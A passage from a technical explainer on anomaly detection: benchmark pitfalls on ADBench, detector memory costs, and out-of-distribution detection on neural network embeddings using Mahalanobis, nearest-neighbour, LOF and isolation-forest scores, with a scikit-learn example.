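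The in-context models fall between these groups. They need no training on the new table, but the network has to compare each test row with the whole training set. When Wei and Armanfard timed ICLAD on a high-end GPU, only the classical detectors had a shorter total running time. ICLAD was trained on tables with up to 12,000 rows and 512 features, so larger tables have to be subsampled.

The memory a fitted detector needs follows from what it stores:

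- Nearest neighbours and LOF keep all the training rows. A million rows with 100 features take 800 MB in double precision.
- A one-class SVM keeps only its support vectors, so a smaller `nu` usually saves memory.
- An isolation forest with default settings has at most 511 nodes in each of its 100 trees. This takes a few megabytes, however large the training set is.
- An ellipse for 100 features needs a matrix of 10,000 numbers, or 80 kB.
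- PRISM has about 41,000 network weights on average, the figure that its developers compare with other networks, but its covariance matrix for 512 features adds another 262,144 numbers.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

The 2026 comparisons on ADBench use mostly the same datasets, so they share those datasets' flaws. Many of the datasets began as classification problems, with one or more classes relabelled as anomalies. For the ten datasets made from images and text, Han and colleagues took one class as normal and reduced the others to 5% of the rows. These anomalies come from a different process than the normal rows, as the definition requires, but they need not be unusual.

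On the Yeast dataset, where 34% of the rows count as anomalies, nearest neighbours scored 0.458 after clean training, the isolation forest 0.417 and TACTIC 0.485. All three did worse than guessing, because the anomalies lie where normal rows are dense. A detector that gains a few points on such a dataset is not necessarily better at finding machine faults.

Anomalies are also far more common in the benchmarks than in most applications. Their median share in the 47 tables is 6.25%, with 16 tables above 10% and four below 1%. At the median share, 84% of the alarms in the earlier base-rate example would be correct, instead of 7%.

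The usual test after training on clean data makes this worse. Like Wei and Armanfard, Yi and colleagues tested on half of the normal rows and all the anomalies. Pima, a diabetes dataset, has 500 normal rows and 268 anomalies, so more than half of its test rows are anomalies. Even random scores would have an average precision of about 0.52 on it.

F1 scores depend on the threshold too, and the studies set it very differently. Niimi reports F1 at the best possible threshold, which requires labels for the test data to find. Even so, LOF, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM scored only 0.25 to 0.28 on Bank Marketing, where flagging every customer would score 0.21.

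Marszałek and colleagues instead used the detectors' default thresholds. On clean data, TACTIC had a mean F1 of 0.655, nearest neighbours 0.582 and the isolation forest 0.477. But PyOD's default threshold flags about 10% of normal rows, which is far too many when anomalies are rare. On Http, a dataset of web connections with 0.39% anomalies, nearest neighbours ranked the test rows almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, but had an F1 of only 0.21. A detector would be expected to have about that F1 if it found all of about 39 anomalies among 3,000 test rows but also flagged 10% of the normal ones. A cut-off chosen on a calibration set to give a false alarm rate of 0.5% would have flagged about 15 normal rows instead of 300 and raised the F1 to about 0.84 without changing the detector.

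## How well do these detectors work on the features of a neural network?

The detectors described so far work on tables in which each column measures something. Images and text do not come in that form, and a detector fitted to pixel values or word counts usually performs poorly. The common remedy is to pass each input through a trained neural network and fit an ordinary detector to the vectors that one of its last layers produces, called embeddings or feature vectors. When the network is a classifier already in use, the task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the data the classifier was trained on.

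### Why raw pixels and words are poor features

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a row of 150,528 numbers, but the distance between two such rows is a poor guide to whether the photographs show similar things. If a fine checkerboard of alternating black (0) and white (1) pixels moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips, and the distance between the two pictures is as large as it can be. A plain grey picture is only half as far from the original, so a nearest-neighbour detector trained on the original board would score the grey picture as more normal than the shifted board. In real photographs, a small movement or a change of light has a milder version of the same effect. An isolation forest has a different problem, because it splits on one pixel at a time and almost any brightness is ordinary for a single pixel.

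Word counts lose the order of the words. "The pump heated the oil" and "the oil heated the pump" have identical counts.

The network does not always need training. Yi and colleagues also built a version of PRISM for photographs. It passes each photograph through five blocks of random filters and computes a separate Mahalanobis distance at each position. On 27 categories of industrial inspection images, its mean AUROC for whole images was 0.904. This probably works because an inspection camera shows each part of an object in roughly the same place. Recognising an unfamiliar animal in an arbitrary photograph is harder, since the features have to ignore position and lighting.

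### From a network to a detector

1. Choose a network trained on similar inputs, and run all the normal data through it.
2. Take the vector from the layer just before the class scores. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or part of one), so these have to be combined. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, found that the vector of the last token usually worked better than the average over all tokens.
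3. Divide each vector by its length.
4. Reduce the number of dimensions, if the detector needs it.
5. Fit the detector, and set its threshold on a calibration set that has gone through the same steps.

In scikit-learn this takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.decomposition import PCA
from sklearn.neighbors import LocalOutlierFactor
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
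from sklearn.preprocessing import Normalizer

detector = make_pipeline(
    Normalizer(),
    PCA(n_components=100),
    LocalOutlierFactor(n_neighbors=20, novelty=True),
)
detector.fit(train_vectors)

cal = np.sort(detector.score_samples(calibration_vectors))
k = int(0.05 * (len(cal) + 1))
flagged = detector.score_samples(new_vectors) < cal[k - 1]
```

The code needs at least 19 calibration vectors for its 5% target. `Normalizer` rescales each row to length 1, whereas `StandardScaler` rescales each column.

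`PCA` keeps the directions in which normal vectors vary most. It speeds up the neighbour search and is nearly unavoidable for `EllipticEnvelope`, because scikit-learn recommends having more than p² rows for p features. That means about 590,000 rows for 768 features, but only 10,000 for 100 components. After `PCA`, an anomaly that differs from normal vectors only in the discarded directions can no longer be detected.

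The `gamma` setting of a one-class SVM needs some care. For vectors of length 1 whose entries average about zero, the default is close to 1. This gives a wide kernel, since two vectors at right angles still have a similarity of exp(−2) ≈ 0.14.

### Near and far, and the 95% measure

*OpenOOD* (2022), the standard benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, divides these images into two groups. Near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they show, such as animals of an unfamiliar species. Far-OOD images also look obviously different, as house numbers do beside photographs of animals. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

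For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the OpenOOD code repository lists the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets as near outliers, and iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O as far outliers. A third group contains distorted or redrawn pictures of ImageNet classes. The repository includes more than 50 detection methods.

*PyTorch-OOD* (Kirchheim, 2022) introduced a Python library of the same name that provides detectors, datasets and trained networks through one interface. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the library had 19 methods in May 2023, when OpenOOD had 40. PyTorch-OOD's documentation now lists more than a dozen methods that work on feature vectors alone, including both scores explained below. The library gives outliers higher scores, the opposite of scikit-learn's convention.

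Most papers in this field report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. The papers discussed here treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs that it also accepts. In the terms used for the other detectors, this is the share of anomalies missed at a false alarm rate of 5%.

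Some evaluation code counts the foreign inputs as positive instead. The threshold is then set to catch 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the false alarm rate. The two versions can give very different numbers. Suppose that higher scores are more abnormal, that normal scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that anomaly scores are Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. FPR95 is then 43% in the first version and 90% in the second, while the AUROC is 0.81 in both. All the percentages below use the first version, and "missed" means missed at a 5% false alarm rate.

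### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of a classifier. Since a single ellipse suits only one cluster, the method uses one mean per class. Write zᵢ for the vector of training input i, N for the number of inputs and N_c for the number in class c:

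μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ zᵢ, summed over class c

Σ = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ, summed over all inputs, each with the mean of its own class

score(z) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, so lower scores are more abnormal, as in scikit-learn. To compute it with scikit-learn, you can subtract each training vector's class mean from it and fit `EmpiricalCovariance(assume_centered=True)` to the results. Calling the fitted object's `mahalanobis` method on the new vector minus each class mean gives the squared distances, and the score is the negative of the smallest one.

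All classes share one covariance matrix because a class with fewer examples than features has a covariance matrix that cannot be inverted, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 images per class, and ResNet-50, a common network for it, produces 2,048 features. Pooling the classes gives about a million vectors to estimate the shared matrix.

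Using one pooled variance for all classes works badly when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 on a single feature. The pooled standard deviation is 2.24, and a 5% false alarm rate puts the cut-off 4.9 units from each mean. Nearly all the false alarms then come from the wider class, while an input from neither class can lie almost five standard deviations from the narrower class's mean and still be accepted.

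### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They divide every vector by its length and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

score(z) = −‖z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is that neighbour, also at length 1. For two such vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cos(angle), so only their directions matter. Scikit-learn has no detector class for this score, but `NearestNeighbors` returns the distances.

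Without the division by length, the share of anomalies missed on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. In the networks Sun and colleagues examined, familiar images produced longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

A validation procedure selected k values of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The method also tolerates heavy subsampling. With 1% of the ImageNet vectors and k reduced to 10, it missed 54.3% of anomalies, compared with 54.7% when it used all the vectors.

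### How normalising the length changed the ranking

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score clearly beat the Mahalanobis distance on average. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the Mahalanobis distance's poor performance to vector length, and corrected for this by normalising the vectors before computing the means and the covariance. The table gives the share of anomalies missed.

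| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, length 1 | k-th neighbour, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | – | 29.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet | 87.4% | – | 54.7% |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet, contrastive training | – | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Müller and Hein, CIFAR-100, 8 networks | 52.5% | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| Müller and Hein, ImageNet, 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |
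| Müller and Hein, ImageNet, contrastive ResNet-50 | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |

Across the 44 networks, the plain Mahalanobis distance missed from 20% to 96% of anomalies. After normalisation the range was 18% to 53%, and only three networks did worse than before. Two of those three were trained with a recipe that already produced vectors of nearly constant length.

Müller and Hein found that, in the network SwinV2-B, long feature vectors got abnormal scores and short ones got normal scores, whether or not the image resembled the training data. Blank and single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector can miss them. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of a training vector from its own class mean equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for this network. A vector of zeros is at squared distance μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c from the mean of class c, so it is closer than the average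 training vector whenever that value is below 1,024. On 17 simple noise tests with SwinV2-B, the plain distance failed 10 and the normalised distance failed none.

Normalisation also made the classes more alike in spread. At a 5% false alarm rate, the false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalisation and from 728 afterwards.

The third and last rows of the table give conflicting results, although both apply the Mahalanobis distance to vectors of length 1 from a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which pulls vectors of the same class together and pushes the others apart. Sun and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class and used an easier set of foreign images, without the near-OOD collections. The nearest-neighbour score may still be better for some networks, but the 2022 finding that it beats the Mahalanobis distance in general no longer holds.

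The normalised distance also has no settings to choose, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out, whereas the nearest-neighbour score needs a k. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the same distances, using the variance of an input's distances to the class means.

Near-OOD images remain hard to detect. With ConvNeXtV2-B, one of the better networks, the normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 22.4% of NINCO and 46.9% of SSB-hard, which are near-OOD datasets, but only 1.3% of iNaturalist and 7.8% of OpenImage-O, which are far-OOD. It also missed 26.5% of Texture, more than it missed of NINCO, although Texture is classed as far-OOD. Some of these misses are not errors, because most of the OOD datasets in OpenOOD contain a few images of the training classes.

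### One-class SVM, isolation forest and LOF on embeddings

Three studies compare scikit-learn's detectors with these distance scores on the same vectors. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and fitted all the detectors to its vectors. Xiao and Fan tested 12 text collections with 33 embeddings each, and trained on normal texts only. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) uses the image and text collections in ADBench and leaves the anomalies in the training data. Its Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest component of a Gaussian mixture, because the data have no class labels. The last two columns average the paper's published AUROCs over ten combinations of collection and network.

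| Detector | Sun and colleagues, images | Xiao and Fan, text | Pasarkar and Dieng, images | Pasarkar and Dieng, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis, Gaussian mixture | – | – | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| LOF | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| One-class SVM | 0.65 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

At a 5% false alarm rate on the CIFAR-10 vectors, nearest neighbours missed 11% of anomalies, LOF 40%, the one-class SVM 52% and the isolation forest 65%.

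The choice of embedding matters more than the choice among the better detectors. When Xiao and Fan picked the best of the 33 embeddings for each text collection, the one-class SVM rose from 0.75 to 0.90 and nearest neighbours from 0.78 to 0.91. That choice used the test labels, which wouldn't be available in practice. Neural detectors had no advantage, with an autoencoder averaging 0.79 and Deep SVDD 0.70.

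LOF depends on clean training data here, as it does with tabular data. On CIFAR-10 vectors from ViT, an image transformer, its AUROC was 0.52 with contaminated training data, while the isolation forest reached 0.88. The anomalies are images from the other nine classes. A good network places images of the same class close together, so the anomalies probably had other anomalies as near neighbours, which led LOF to score them as normal.

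A larger k can help with such groups. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) uses scikit-learn's `LocalOutlierFactor` with 100 neighbours on 384-dimensional embeddings of images from the Euclid space telescope. It sets `contamination=0.1` and keeps as candidates for inspection only the flagged objects that are also among the 2% furthest from the centre of a two-dimensional map of the embeddings.

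### Why isolation forests fall behind

A likely explanation is that a network spreads information over hundreds of features, while an isolation forest splits on one at a time. Suppose a vector has 512 independent, standardised features and an anomaly shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. Ranking points by how far one feature lies from its average gives an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Ranking them by squared distance from the average over all 512 features combines the small shifts and gives 0.99. Using only 100 of the features lowers the AUROC to 0.87.

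An isolation forest uses much less information about each point than a distance does, because it makes at most 800 splits per point, and each split records only which side of a random value the point falls on.

Sloping cuts would not solve the problem in this example, so the direction of the cuts is not the only cause. The shifts add up to a vector of length 0.5 × √512 = 11.3, but a random direction typically captures only 1/√512 of that length, which is again half a standard deviation.

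Pasarkar and Dieng found similar results. Deep Isolation Forest, which grows its trees on the outputs of random neural networks, averaged 0.74 on images and 0.57 on text, compared with 0.73 and 0.56 for the ordinary isolation forest. LODA, which builds histograms along random directions, did slightly worse than the ordinary forest on both.

In the text experiments, the gap also widens with the number of features. Nearest neighbours beat the isolation forest by 3 points of AUROC on GloVe embeddings, which have 300 dimensions, by 6 on BERT embeddings, which have 1,024, and by 10 on average over all 33 embeddings, most of which have 4,096. The embeddings also differ in quality, so dimension may not be the only cause.

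The isolation forest beat nearest neighbours on three of the five image collections with vectors from ViT, and on none of them with vectors from the older network ResNet-18. ViT may concentrate the relevant differences in fewer features, but nobody has checked this.

Detectors that treat features separately can also do well. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight PyOD detectors on eight text embeddings, with about 3% anomalies in the data. COPOD had the highest AUROC on spam emails (0.96), and ECOD had the highest on spam text messages (0.88). Both add up evidence from every feature, which works if spam shifts many features in a consistent direction. But ECOD averaged only 0.63 in Xiao and Fan's tests. In *TAD-Bench*, nearest neighbours were among the most reliable detectors at default settings.

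### When the embedding lacks the information

A detector can't find a difference that the network's features don't preserve. Cao and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.8 for many combinations of embedding and detector on spam, but rarely above 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language, where the anomalies are scattered among ordinary messages.

The detectors also work poorly on sentiment. Xiao and Fan treated positive film reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalies. In a smaller test, nearest neighbours on embeddings from the language model Mistral-7B had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54 on two review collections. When they gave a version of the model 100 normal reviews and asked it to rate new ones, it reached 0.73 and 0.82. Over all 12 collections, however, the embeddings did better than the prompts, with 0.79 against 0.56. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and current models would probably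 do better when prompted.

Features can also capture the wrong information. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tests detectors on surveillance video, using features from a network that received no further training. With training and test video from the same dataset, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.707 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.704. With test video from a different dataset, they fell to 0.505 and 0.497, no better than chance. The two detectors work differently but failed by nearly the same amount, because the features mostly encoded what each scene looked like. Recalibrating the threshold would not help, since the ranking itself is random. A detector moved to a new camera therefore needs new normal footage and possibly a different network.
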